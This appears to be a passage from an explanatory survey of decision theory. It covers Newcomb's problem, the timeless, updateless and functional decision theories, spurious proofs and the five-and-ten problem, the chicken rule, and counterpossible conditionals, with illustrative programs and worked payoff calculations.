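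The errors could also come from the agent. Suppose Omega always computes her algorithm's output correctly, but 1% of the time her hand slips and she does the opposite. Omega is still right about her act 99% of the time.

- Output "one box": 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $1,000,010
- Output "both boxes": 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990

One-boxing wins wherever the errors arise, so Newcomb's problem doesn't separate the innards graph from the algorithm graph.

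### A prisoner's dilemma against the same algorithm

Salamon distinguishes them with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating, and never meet again. The agent's payoffs might be as follows, and the other player's are the mirror image.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
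| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

The other player is Clippy, a stock character on LessWrong that cares only about paper clips. Clippy runs the same algorithm as the agent but cannot scan her. Let q be the probability that Clippy cooperates.

On the action graph, q is the same whatever the agent does. Cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q, so defecting is better by 1 + q.

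The innards graph gives the same figures, because the agent's circuitry has no physical effect on Clippy. This is true even if one factory built both machines to the same design. The intervention cuts the arrow from the factory to the agent's circuitry and leaves Clippy's circuitry as it was. (If Clippy could scan her, and cooperated only with cooperative circuitry, she would do better to cooperate.)

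On the algorithm graph, one output determines what both machines do. The agent cooperates because she gets 3 if that output is "cooperate" and 1 if it is "defect".

Salamon adds that the agent must think it "sufficiently likely" that Clippy runs her algorithm. With these payoffs we can work out how likely. Let r be the probability that it does, and suppose that otherwise it cooperates with probability q regardless of what she does. Cooperating is then better when

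r > (1 + q) / (3 + q)

This threshold is one third if an unrelated Clippy would always defect and one half if it would always cooperate, so the agent doesn't need to be close to certain.

But she does need to know what "the same algorithm" means. Yudkowsky (2010) distinguishes an algorithm, whose output can vary with its inputs, from a computation, which is an algorithm with particular inputs and so always has the same output. If the agent's goals count as an input, she and Clippy run the same algorithm but different computations. They will act alike only if the difference in goals doesn't affect the decision. That seems plausible when the payoffs are symmetrical, but someone has to judge that it's true before representing both machines with a single node.

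### Timeless decision theory

Salamon took the algorithm node from Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. Yudkowsky summarizes the theory as the rule that an agent should choose as if she controlled the output of the computation she carries out, including everywhere else that computation runs.

His argument for the node starts with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are both about to compute 678 × 987. You have inspected every transistor in both. You haven't worked out the product, but someone trustworthy has told you that it is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you think the two are equally likely.

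In an ordinary causal graph, the two calculators' displays are uncorrelated once you know the complete starting state of both machines. The graph therefore implies a 25% chance that the calculator in Mongolia shows 669,186 and the one on Neptune shows 669,168. But nobody who trusts the calculators would pay even ten cents for a bet that wins $100 if that happens. Yudkowsky removes the error by adding a variable for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display.

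The variable represents our uncertainty about the product, so he denies that using it commits him to an abstract number that changes the displays. He argues that this uncertainty follows the same rules as uncertainty about a physical common cause. If three calculators computed 123 × 456, and two showed 56,088 while one showed 56,086, we would treat the displays as noisy evidence about a single answer.

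Yudkowsky then applies the idea to decisions. Andy is a mind running on a computer. At 7am Omega copies him and his surroundings, runs the copy to see which boxes it takes, and fills or empties the opaque box accordingly. Andy makes his own choice at 8am. In Yudkowsky's graph, arrows run from the output of Andy's computation to both his choice and the copy's, and another runs from the copy's choice to the contents of the box. Andy can use this graph to deliberate, and an onlooker can use it to predict his choice.

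After watching a thousand games, Bob, a causal decision theorist, expects a full box whenever he sees a player take only one. But when his own turn comes, he switches to a graph in which his choice and the prediction are unconnected. Yudkowsky asks why Bob thinks he is a special case. If Omega predicts by running copies of the players, Bob is also imagining that one computation has two different outputs, which he knows can't happen.

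A timeless agent also imagines something impossible. Her computation has only one output, so every other output she considers is mathematically impossible. Yudkowsky's defence is that she doesn't yet know which outputs are impossible, so considering them doesn't contradict anything she knows.

To make a decision, she builds the graph, conditions on what she knows about the starting state of her computation, and then picks the act A with the highest value of

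Σ P(this computation yields A □→ outcome | rest of the universe) × U(outcome)

Intervening on the output of an agent's computation can give a different answer from conditioning on her act. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a gene makes people likely to chew gum and also likely to die of throat abscesses, though chewing gum gives some protection against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewers die more often overall because most of them have the gene, so an evidential agent might decide not to chew. But the output of the agent's computation doesn't affect her genes. A timeless agent therefore keeps her probability of having the gene fixed and chews the gum, which lowers her risk of death by ten percentage points if she has the gene and by three if she doesn't.

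Yudkowsky also considers how Omega could predict Andy without copying every detail. Omega might run a million simulations of him in rooms with walls of various colours, but never green. The real Andy's room is green. If 999 out of every 1,000 simulated Andys take one box, Omega can be 99.9% confident that the real one will. This works as long as Andy doesn't know that green marks the real room, since he might then reason differently there than in the simulations.

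The walls and the calculators are fairly easy cases because it's clear what the two processes have in common. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky admitted that his theory was incomplete for harder cases, such as a computation that reasons about another one without simulating it exactly. He noted that philosophers' decision problems avoid this difficulty because the story specifies the graph.

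### Objections to the algorithm node

One reader of Salamon's post said that "platonic computation" was starting to sound like phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought escaped from things as they burned. Nesov, who had posed the counterfactual mugging, developed the complaint in a comment thread, *What do you mean by "where" in reference to a mathematical abstraction?* He could picture a computation running on his PC or in his head, but he was suspicious of one that had no location yet was supposed to connect his head with Omega's.

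Nesov compared this to seeing two similar plants. We can form a picture of each and notice that the pictures match, without calling the plants instances of one ideal plant. He wanted to relate two deliberations in the same way, directly and through their physics. He added that for some pairs of programs we will never know whether they give the same results for the same inputs, so we can't always say which abstract object a program corresponds to.

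Wei Dai, who was working on updateless decision theory, thought that Nesov had misread the term. Nesov took an abstract computation to be a mapping from inputs to outputs. Dai said that Yudkowsky meant the process a brain carries out, described in terms of neurons rather than particles. (Yudkowsky's later theory with Soares, functional decision theory, is named after the mapping.)

The complaint about location has little force against Yudkowsky's version of the node, which represents somebody's uncertainty and doesn't need a location. Nesov's alternative is also incomplete. If we know that two calculators are alike, we can expect their displays to match, but we still don't know what to hold fixed when we suppose that one of them shows something else. Tampering with the Mongolian display wouldn't change the one on Neptune, whereas a different product would change both. A decision theory has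 to specify which kind of change the agent is supposing, and the algorithm node makes that distinction.

His point about comparing programs is harder to answer, because whoever draws the graph has to decide which processes get an arrow from the node, and sometimes there may be no way to find out which ones should.

Another reader wanted an extra variable for which algorithm the hardware ends up running, because a cosmic ray might flip a bit in the agent's circuits and change what she does, but it can't change an abstract algorithm. Someone replied that Pearl's graphs already give every variable its own independent source of error. That is enough for a random slip of the hand, as in the calculation above. But if the same fault both affects the agent's act and shows up in Omega's scan of her, the errors are correlated and the fault needs its own variable.

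A commenter under Yudkowsky's post described a game in which a causal machine does better than a timeless one. A contestant enters one machine alongside two timeless machines belonging to Omega, which can read its code. Each of Omega's machines assigns equal probability to playing the contestant's machine and playing its own twin. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets nothing.

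Suppose the contestant enters a causal machine, which always defects. Each of Omega's machines would average 2.5 by cooperating, since half the time its twin cooperates too, but only 1 by defecting, since its twin would also defect. So Omega's machines cooperate, and the contestant's machine gets 6. If she had entered a timeless machine, everyone would have cooperated and her machine would have got 5.

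Yudkowsky called this an interesting dilemma but thought his claims didn't cover it. They were about problems in which Omega's behaviour depends straightforwardly on what the agent decides, whereas in this game the other machines respond to how her machine decides.

### A predictor that reads a coloured dot

In Newcomb's problem, too, the answer can depend on what Omega responds to. A commenter under Salamon's post imagined an Omega that looks only at a dot on the agent's forehead. The dot is red if the agent has a mental fault that makes people answer "one box!" to every question, and blue if the agent's brain works properly. Everyone with a working brain has so far taken both boxes. Omega fills the opaque box if the dot is red and leaves it empty if the dot is blue. Its predictions have all been right, although it has never examined anyone's reasoning.

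An agent with a blue dot gets $1,000 by taking both boxes and nothing by taking one. In a correct graph, the arrow into Omega's prediction comes from the dot. No path leads from her act, circuitry or algorithm to the prediction, so she should take both boxes whichever of the three she sets. The commenter suspected that many two-boxers imagine this kind of Omega, while one-boxers imagine one that simulates the agent.

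Readers replied by asking how Omega came to use the dots. Perhaps it learned the rule by watching people with blue dots, some of whom ran the agent's algorithm. Setting that algorithm's output to "one box" would then change what those people did, and Omega might have learned to fill the box for blue dots. An innards machine could reach the same conclusion if it imagined having different circuitry from a time before Omega learned the rule, and if enough of the people Omega watched had copies of that circuitry. So the innards graph is incomplete unless it specifies when the circuitry changes.

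The commenter answered that this was why he had specified that everyone with a working brain had taken both boxes. That condition seems to block the argument for an agent who uses everything she knows. If those people ran her algorithm on the same inputs, she already knows that its output is "both boxes" and has nothing left to decide. If they didn't, setting her output doesn't change their choices or Omega's rule.

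An agent may not know which kind of Omega she faces, since both kinds can have a perfect record. Suppose she has a blue dot, uses the algorithm graph, and assigns probability s to Omega having simulated her. If Omega didn't simulate her, it read the dot and applied a rule unrelated to her algorithm. One-boxing is then worth s × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000, because the box is empty whichever method Omega used. She should take one box if s is more than 0.1%.

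## Agents as programs and counterfactuals from proofs, 2009 to 2015

A person drawing Yudkowsky's graph has to decide which processes get an arrow from the algorithm node. In 2009, contributors to LessWrong began writing decision problems as computer programs instead, so that the agent could work out the connections from the code. The world is a program U, which calls the agent's program A and returns the agent's payoff. Here is Newcomb's problem, where 1 means taking one box and 2 means taking both.

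```
def U():
    opaque = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0    # Omega's prediction
    if A() == 1:                           # the agent's act
        return opaque
    else:
        return opaque + 1000
```

Omega's prediction and the agent's act are both calls to A, so they always match.

When the agent can observe something before it acts, A takes that observation as an input. In transparent Newcomb, A("full") is what the agent does when it sees a full box. Omega can find this out by running A on "full", even if the real agent never receives that input. Editing the input means calling A with a different argument. Omega can easily work out what the agent would do, but only because we have assumed that the agent is a program whose inputs are separate from its workings.

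The agent's own question is still hard, because A("full") has only one value and the agent wants to know what U would return if A("full") had another.

### Wei Dai's updateless decision theory

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) distinguished two kinds of consequence that the output of an agent program A can have. Its *computational* consequences are what happens in programs that call A. Its *logical* consequences also include what happens in programs that never call A but contain something logically related to it, such as a differently written program that always gives the same output. The agent can't work out all of these consequences for certain, so Dai assumed that it has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that assigns them probabilities. He left the design of that subroutine as an open problem.

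He treated the physical universe as another program with A inside it. An agent that doesn't know which program describes its universe can give each candidate a probability and pick the output with the highest expected utility.

Dai's first example was counterfactual mugging. In the following version, the agent starts with $100, and Omega asks for it on tails. (Dai has heads and tails the other way round.)

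```
def U(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "tails" and A("tails") == "pay":
        balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "heads" and Predict(A, "tails") == "pay":
        balance = balance + 10000
    return balance
```

If Predict is always right, paying is worth $4,950 more on average than refusing, as in Nesov's version. But Predict doesn't have to be very accurate, because paying is better as long as it raises the probability of a "pay" prediction by more than one percentage point.

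The agent makes this calculation after it has heard that the coin fell tails. An ordinary Bayesian agent would have set the probability of heads to zero and would refuse. Dai's agent keeps both runs of the program in the calculation, because its output on the input "tails" affects both. That is why people call the theory *updateless*. In many problems, an updateless agent does the same thing as a Bayesian one. For example, when Dai had his agent predict the colour of each ball drawn from an urn, its best prediction was the proportion of red balls among those left, which is also what Bayesian updating gives.

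Dai's original agent chose an output only for the input it had received, so copies that received different inputs could fail to coordinate. Suppose Omega gives two copies of an agent the numbers 1 and 2 as inputs, and pays each copy $10 if one names the letter A and the other names B. Neither copy can tell which letter is better until it knows what the other will say. If both break the tie by picking A, they get nothing.

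Dai corrected this in 2010 by having the agent choose its whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of a policy f as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where E is a possible history of the world programs and M(f, E) is the probability that the agent's mathematical intuition gives that history if f is its policy. The agent finds the policy with the highest value and then looks up the entry for the input it received. In the lettering game, "A if I am number 1, B if I am number 2" is worth $10, and so is the reverse. The copies still need to break that tie in the same way, which they will if they run the same program.

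### Why choosing a policy is not enough

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) separate two ideas in Dai's theory. The agent chooses a policy instead of an act, and it treats that policy as the output of an abstract program instead of a physical event. They credit the second idea to Yudkowsky and, independently, to Spohn. They use two blackmail problems to show why an agent might need both ideas.

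In *counterfactual blackmail*, a researcher who can perfectly predict a wealthy AI agent has written a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. Only a payment of $100 million from the agent can stop it. The cautious researcher releases the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so a causal agent pays, and the researcher can predict this. An agent that compares policies sees that a policy of refusing keeps the virus from being released.

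In *retro blackmail*, the researcher makes his prediction from a copy of the agent's original source code. The agent may modify itself after he takes the copy and before he decides. A causal agent that chooses among policies still does badly. Its present choice has no physical effect on the copy, so it treats the researcher's prediction as fixed and concludes that committing to refuse can only lose money. If it instead supposes that its program gives a different output, the copy's output changes too, and refusing is better.

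### Finding the agent in the world

An agent has to know where in the world its program runs before it can suppose that the program gives a different output. A commenter on LessWrong later described this as two steps. The agent first finds and removes every instance of itself in the world program, which leaves holes. It then fills the holes with each policy in turn and runs the result. The result contains no contradiction, because the agent that would have chosen otherwise is no longer in the program.

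Filling the holes is routine, but finding the instances is much harder because different code can compute the same function as A, and no general procedure can tell whether two arbitrary programs compute the same function.

If there were such a procedure, we could use it to tell whether any given program M ever finishes. We would write a second program that, given a number n, runs M for n steps and returns 1 if M has finished by then and 0 if it hasn't. We would then use the procedure to compare this program with one that always returns 0, since the two agree on every n exactly when M never finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that nothing can tell whether a program ever finishes for all programs.

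This doesn't stop an agent from recognising itself in particular cases. It might find an exact copy of itself, or prove that two programs are equivalent. If both programs always finish and can receive only a few inputs, the agent could run them on every input and compare the results. But producing the same output is the wrong test anyway, for two reasons.

Computing the same function is too broad a test for being an instance of the agent when the agent has few inputs. Suppose the agent's program takes no input and returns "no". A slip of paper with "no" written on it computes the same function. If the agent counts the slip as an instance of itself, it will conclude that answering "yes" would change the writing on the paper, along with every other "no" in the world.

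It is also too strict, because an imperfect predictor doesn't compute the same function as the agent. Soares and Fallenstein's example is a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

- Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
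- Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

The agent should cooperate, but it won't see this if it looks only for programs equivalent to its own.

### Letting the agent search for proofs

*What a reduction of "could" could look like*, a LessWrong post from 2010, describes an agent that doesn't need a separate step for finding itself. *What a reduction of "could" could look like* gives the agent the source code of both U and A. The agent searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of sentences of the form

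A() = a → U() = u

and then returns the action a for which it has found the largest u. In Newcomb's problem, it can prove from the code of U alone that A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000 and that A() = 2 → U() = 1,000. So it takes one box.

A commenter pointed out that this still works if nobody has labelled the agent's instances. U might contain two differently written programs, one for Omega's prediction and one for the act. If the agent can prove that both are equivalent to its own code, it can prove the same two sentences.

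The arrow in these sentences is weaker than "if it did a, the result would be u". In arithmetic, "A() = 2 → U() = u" is false only if A returns 2 and U returns something other than u. Since the agent returns 1, every sentence that starts with "A() = 2 →" is true, including one in which U returns a billion dollars.

The agent nevertheless won't find a proof of the billion-dollar sentence, as long as arithmetic proves only truths. If it found one, it would return 2 to get the money. U would then return $1,000, as its code specifies, and arithmetic would have proved a false sentence. The same argument rules out a proof of any other sentence that would lead the agent to take an action by overstating its payoff.

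If the agent proves a statement that puts an action's utility too low, and so doesn't take that action, nothing happens that could make the statement false.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. The following programs are modelled on those in *Embedded Agency* (2019).

```
def U():
    if A() == 5: return 5
    else: return 10

def A():
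    search for a short enough proof of a sentence of the form
        (A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y), with x > y
    if the search finds one: return 5
    else: return 10
```

The agent's rule is to take the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 is worth more. The agent takes the $5, even though this rule looks reasonable. Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

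1. Suppose P has a short enough proof.
2. The search then finds a proof of a sentence in which 5 has the higher payoff.
3. So A returns 5.
4. So U returns 5, and the first half of P is true.
5. A doesn't return 10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
6. So if P is provable, P is true.

The argument so far shows only that if P is provable, then P is true. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, can prove this too, because numbers can encode both programs and proofs. By Löb's theorem, any system of this kind that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P. So a proof of P exists, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

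The proof of Löb's theorem uses Gödel's methods to construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. Then arithmetic proves "if L is provable, then P", and it also proves that L is provable, since a proof of L can be checked within arithmetic. So P is provable, and by the assumption of the theorem, P is true. We have shown, inside arithmetic, that if L is provable, then P. This is equivalent to L, so L is provable, and therefore so is P.

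P is a *spurious counterfactual*. It is true and its proof is valid, but P's second half holds only because the agent leaves the $10 behind, which it does because it has proved P.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to the argument's step from "P is provable" to "the agent's search finds a proof of P". For a search with a length limit, the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem that tracks proof length, which *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) supplies. Its main example is FairBot, which cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma only if it finds a proof, within its limit, that its opponent will cooperate. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, both find the proof and cooperate, provided that the limit is large enough. The proof is self-fulfilling, like those that can mislead a single agent, but here it helps both agents. *Robust Cooperation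 in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) had already given the result for agents with no such limit, and credits it to Vladimir Slepnev. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gets the same kind of cooperation from a weaker assumption about how long it takes to verify a proof within the system.

The same critic complains that an agent like this has been rigged to look for one kind of sentence. The complaint is fair, because a proof that the $10 is worth more would not change what the agent does. But an agent can also act on a spurious proof without being rigged to do so. cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, starts from a rigged case, in which a separate program looks only for a spurious proof and gives it to the agent. The agent checks that the proof is valid and takes the worse action. cousin_it then changes the world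 so that the better action triggers a long calculation before the agent gets its reward. A genuine proof of that action's value is now longer because it has to include the calculation. The spurious proof can leave the calculation out, because it shows that the agent never triggers it. An agent that starts with whichever actions seem likely to have short proofs may therefore find the spurious one first.

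### Acting against any proof of one's own action

The usual remedy is to have the agent do whatever it can prove it won't do. An agent of this kind works as follows.

1. If arithmetic proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a value u such that arithmetic proves A() = a → U() = u.
3. Return the action with the highest value.

LessWrong contributors call step 1 the *chicken rule*, because the agent plays chicken with any proof about what it will do. If arithmetic proves only true statements, step 1 never takes effect. A proof of A() ≠ 10, for example, would make A return 10, so the proved statement would be false.

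The rule blocks the argument of the five-and-ten problem at line 3. Suppose again that P is provable. Then arithmetic proves that taking the $10 bill yields nothing, and it also proves, from the code of U, that taking it yields $10. Both can be true only if A doesn't return 10, so arithmetic proves A() ≠ 10. By step 1, the agent then takes the $10, which makes P false. "If P is provable, then P" no longer follows, so Löb's theorem can't be applied. The same reasoning shows that arithmetic can't prove two different values for any action, so the agent compares the correct values.

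To apply step 1 of the chicken rule, the agent has to know whether a proof exists anywhere in an infinite list, which no ordinary computer can always determine. The rule was therefore proposed for an agent with a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that answers such questions. The agent also gets stuck if some action has no provable value, which can easily happen when the world contains other agents that aren't copies of it.

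*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* reports that the same spurious counterfactuals arise when agents use learned probabilities for mathematical statements instead of proofs. It compares the chicken rule to a fix in which the agent takes each action at random with some small probability, so that it always has evidence about what happens. But this evidence can mislead the agent. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent takes the best action only if cosmic rays have hit it. When it considers that action, it infers that it has been damaged and would pay a lot to be reset, so the action may look worse than it is.

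Making the probabilities accurate doesn't solve the problem either. A commenter under the 2010 post imagined a world that pays $1,000 for action 1 and $5 for action 2, and an agent that gives 99% probability to each of these sentences:

- A() = 1 → U() = 1
- A() = 2 → U() = 5

The agent takes action 2 and gets $5. Both sentences are then true, so checking the agent's probabilities against the facts would reveal no error.

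### Short proofs as a mark of genuine counterfactuals

A non-spurious proof of what an action pays often uses little more than the code of U. Many spurious proofs go through a proof that the agent won't take the action, which seems a roundabout way to reach a conclusion about money. Scott Garrabrant therefore conjectured informally that if "φ → ψ" has a short proof, and "φ → not ψ" has only a much longer one or none, then ψ is what would have happened if φ had been true.

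*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* tests this with two short programs. Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent if it doesn't prove any contradiction.

```
def A():
    look for a PA proof of "A() = 1 → U() = 10"
    return 1 if there is one, and 2 if there is none

def U():
    if A() == 2: return 5
    return 10 if PA is consistent, and 0 if it is not
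```

Mathematicians generally believe that PA is consistent, so it seems clear that action 1 would give U() = 10. But PA proves that A() = 1 → U() = 0. The argument, which takes place entirely inside PA, runs roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that A returns 1 and U doesn't return 0.
2. U would have returned 0 if PA were inconsistent, so PA is consistent.
3. A returned 1, so its search succeeded, and PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10".
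4. PA can confirm that this proof exists, so it proves that A returns 1 and therefore that U returns 10.
5. U returns 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
6. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. This contradicts line 2.

PA has no proof of the opposite, A() = 1 → U() ≠ 0. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so A's search would succeed, A would return 1, and U would return 0. PA can't rule this case out, since it can't prove its own consistency. So by Garrabrant's test, if the agent had taken action 1, it would have got nothing, and arithmetic would have been inconsistent. (The agent actually takes action 2 and gets 5.)

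The fault is visible at line 3 of the proof, so recognizing it doesn't depend on our intuitions about inconsistent arithmetic, which may be unreliable. The reasoning there goes from the agent's action back to the proof search that caused it, and then to a conclusion about arithmetic. Lewis excluded this kind of backtracking from counterfactuals about physical events. Pearl's interventions exclude it by cutting a variable off from its causes, but nobody had found a way to make the corresponding cut in a mathematical proof.

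The example also works when both sentences are provable and only the lengths of their proofs differ. If A searches only proofs of length up to n, PA can prove that A() = 1 → U() = 10. The proof works through the whole search, shows that A returns 2, and concludes that anything follows from A() = 1. Every such proof is longer than n, since A would otherwise have found it and returned 1. The length of the proof that A() = 1 → U() = 0 grows only with the logarithm of n. The shorter proof therefore gives the wrong answer, and the gap between the two lengths can be made as large as we like by increasing n.

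### What Soares and Fallenstein found missing

Soares and Fallenstein wrote their assessment as a technical report, and a 2015 conference accepted a shorter version. They considered both ways of making Dai's theory precise. To use a graph, someone has to identify the algorithms in a detailed physical description of the world, recognise the same algorithm in another programming language or in deliberately obscured code, and say how changing one algorithm affects others that merely resemble it. They knew of no general method for any of this.

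They thought proofs were more promising, because a search through all proofs will find the ones that identify the agent. Their algorithm takes the code of a world and of an agent in it, goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and returns the first policy it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. In retro blackmail, the outcomes are losing nothing, losing $100 million and losing $150 million. The algorithm starts with losing nothing. It can prove that refusing leads to that outcome, but not that paying does, so it returns refusing.

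When an agent uses this algorithm to make its own choices, the order of the search has the same effect as the chicken rule. If arithmetic proved that the agent wouldn't choose some policy, it would also prove that choosing this policy leads to the best outcome, since anything follows from a falsehood. The agent might then choose that policy, or another policy that it had proved it wouldn't choose. Either way, arithmetic would have proved something false.

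That protection disappears when the algorithm evaluates another agent. Suppose a program can return High, Med or Low, for payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and its code always returns Low. Arithmetic easily proves that the program doesn't return Med, and so proves that if it returned Med the payoff would be 3. If the algorithm tries Med before High, it declares Med the best choice. The 2010 post describes the same limit in its own method, which explains an agent's counterfactuals about itself but fails badly when one agent applies it to another.

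The right answer isn't obvious, since nothing in the program could have led it to choose High. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent too. An outsider can easily predict a program like this one by running it, but to work out how well it would have done with another output, the outsider has to suppose something that its code rules out.

Even an agent that evaluates its own policies correctly can do badly. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev, a human and an agent that can simulate her each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise neither gets anything. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor, so she writes 9, expecting it to foresee this. It does, and its best option is to write 1.

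Soares and Fallenstein also wanted a theory that works with probabilities, since most real decisions involve outcomes that nobody can prove in advance. An agent using such a theory would have to calculate its expected utility on the supposition that its program returns something it doesn't return. If the agent knows its own output, that supposition has probability zero. Evidential decision theory already had this difficulty with acts the agent is certain not to perform. If a fixed program did return something else, some law of logic would have to fail, and Soares and Fallenstein could not say which one or how its failure would affect the output of other programs. They were not sure that these questions have meaningful answers.

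## Functional decision theory and the question of what runs the same function, 2017 to 2021

Soares and Fallenstein could not say which law of logic would fail if a fixed program returned a different output. In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares proposed *functional decision theory*, which an agent can use without knowing this, as long as somebody gives her a suitable graph. The theory keeps the algorithm node from Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, but the node stands for the output of a mathematical function, meaning a fixed assignment of outputs to inputs.

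### The definition

An agent who follows the theory has her probabilities, a graph and an observation x. One node in the graph, written F(x) here, stands for the output of her decision function when it receives that observation. (The function also takes her probabilities and the graph as inputs.) She chooses the action a with the highest value of

E(V | do(F(x) = a))

where V is the utility of the outcome. A causal agent does a similar calculation but sets her physical act instead.

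The two agents also treat observations differently. A causal agent who sees a full box conditions on that fact, so the box is full in every scenario she considers. A functional agent uses the observation to choose which node to set. She sets F(full) if she sees a full box and F(empty) if she sees an empty one, and the contents of the box can still vary. This is why she takes one box in transparent Newcomb. When she imagines F(full) returning "take both", she also imagines that Omega predicted it and that the box in front of her is probably empty.

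Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked a more general tool that could take any mathematical sentence and work out what else would hold if it were true. It might calculate, for example, how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They didn't know how to define such a tool, but their theory only requires working out what would follow from sentences about the agent's own output, which can be done with the graph.

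The arrows out of F(x) represent *subjunctive dependence*. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour subjunctively depends on that function. Yudkowsky's calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune are related this way even if they have no common history. If a scribe writes down what one of them displays, her note depends on the answer too, so Yudkowsky and Soares count causal dependence as a special case. But if both calculators happen to be pink, neither one's colour depends on the other's. When the agent imagines a different output, she changes everything that subjunctively depends on it and leaves the rest unchanged.

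### Newcomb's problem and a letter about termites

In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the function's output to both the agent's act and Omega's prediction, so both change when the agent sets that output. One-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so she takes one box. These values are the same for a timeless agent.

By this point she can be nearly certain that the box is full, but she still doesn't take both boxes. To evaluate taking both, she has to imagine her function returning "both boxes", and Omega's prediction changes with it. She thinks it is a mistake to vary her act while keeping an accurate prediction of it fixed, though she doesn't think any signal travels back in time.

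An evidential agent gets the same figures, but a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from an earlier paper separates the two theories. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter only if exactly one of these is the case:

- There are no termites, and she will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter.
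- There are termites, and she won't pay.

An evidential agent who receives the letter pays, because paying is welcome evidence that she has no termites. The causal and functional agents both refuse, and the table shows why paying is a bad policy.

| | No termites | Termites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She would pay | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000 | No letter, she loses $1,000,000 |
| She would refuse | No letter, she loses nothing | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000,000 |

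If the probability of termites is t, a policy of paying costs an extra (1 − t) × $1,000 on average and does not get rid of any termites.

The causal and functional agents still disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. The causal agent says she would have received the letter, had termites and lost another $1,000, which would make the infallible predictor wrong. The functional agent says she would have had termites but no letter.

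*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented the theory in a philosophy journal. In the title case, which Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss, Death waits in the city where he has predicted the agent will be tomorrow. She is in Damascus and can flee to Aleppo for $1,000. Survival would be worth $1,000,000 to her, but Death's predictions are perfect. A functional agent stays in Damascus and saves the $1,000. A causal agent holds Death's location fixed, so the other city always looks safer than the one she expects to be in.

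Yudkowsky and Soares then offer her, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict, which would give her a 50% chance of survival. She turns it down because she calculates that she already has at least a 50% chance in one of the two cities, although she knows that Death will find her in either.

### A different output or a different function

Like a timeless agent, a functional agent has to imagine outputs that are mathematically impossible. She could avoid this by asking what would happen if she used a different function, which is an ordinary possibility because other agents do use different ones. Yudkowsky and Soares call this variant FDT′. An FDT′ agent goes through a list of functions that doesn't include her own, works out how well she would do with each, and copies the choice of the best one.

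Suppose her own function is d and she is considering f, which takes one box. Omega made its prediction by studying d. If she imagines only that f now controls her body, the prediction stays the same, and she gets nothing if Omega predicted two-boxing. For the prediction to change, she has to imagine Omega predicting as if d behaved like f. But d doesn't behave like f, so she is again imagining a mathematical function with an output it doesn't have.

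Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), proposes something close to this variant. He had refereed the paper he criticizes for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, and he published his complaints after the editors rejected the paper. He asks why the agent shouldn't suppose that she is *the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem*. Such agents are possible, so the supposition violates no law of mathematics.

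The argument against FDT′ assumes that the agent gets the new function after Omega has made its prediction. If the agent had been a one-boxer all along, Omega would have studied a one-boxer and filled the box. So Schwarz's supposition, much like Salamon's innards graph, can handle a predictor that examined the agent, but neither can make a distant twin's choice vary with the agent's. For that, the agent has to suppose that the function she shares with her twin returns a different output.

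### Supposing the impossible

Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a *counterpossible*. On the orthodox view, which comes from Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts of counterfactuals, every counterpossible is true. Timothy Williamson defends this view in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, partly with the following argument.

1. Whether "if A, then B" is true depends only on what B is like in the possible worlds where A is true.
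2. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds. So all conditionals with impossible "if" clauses have the same truth value.
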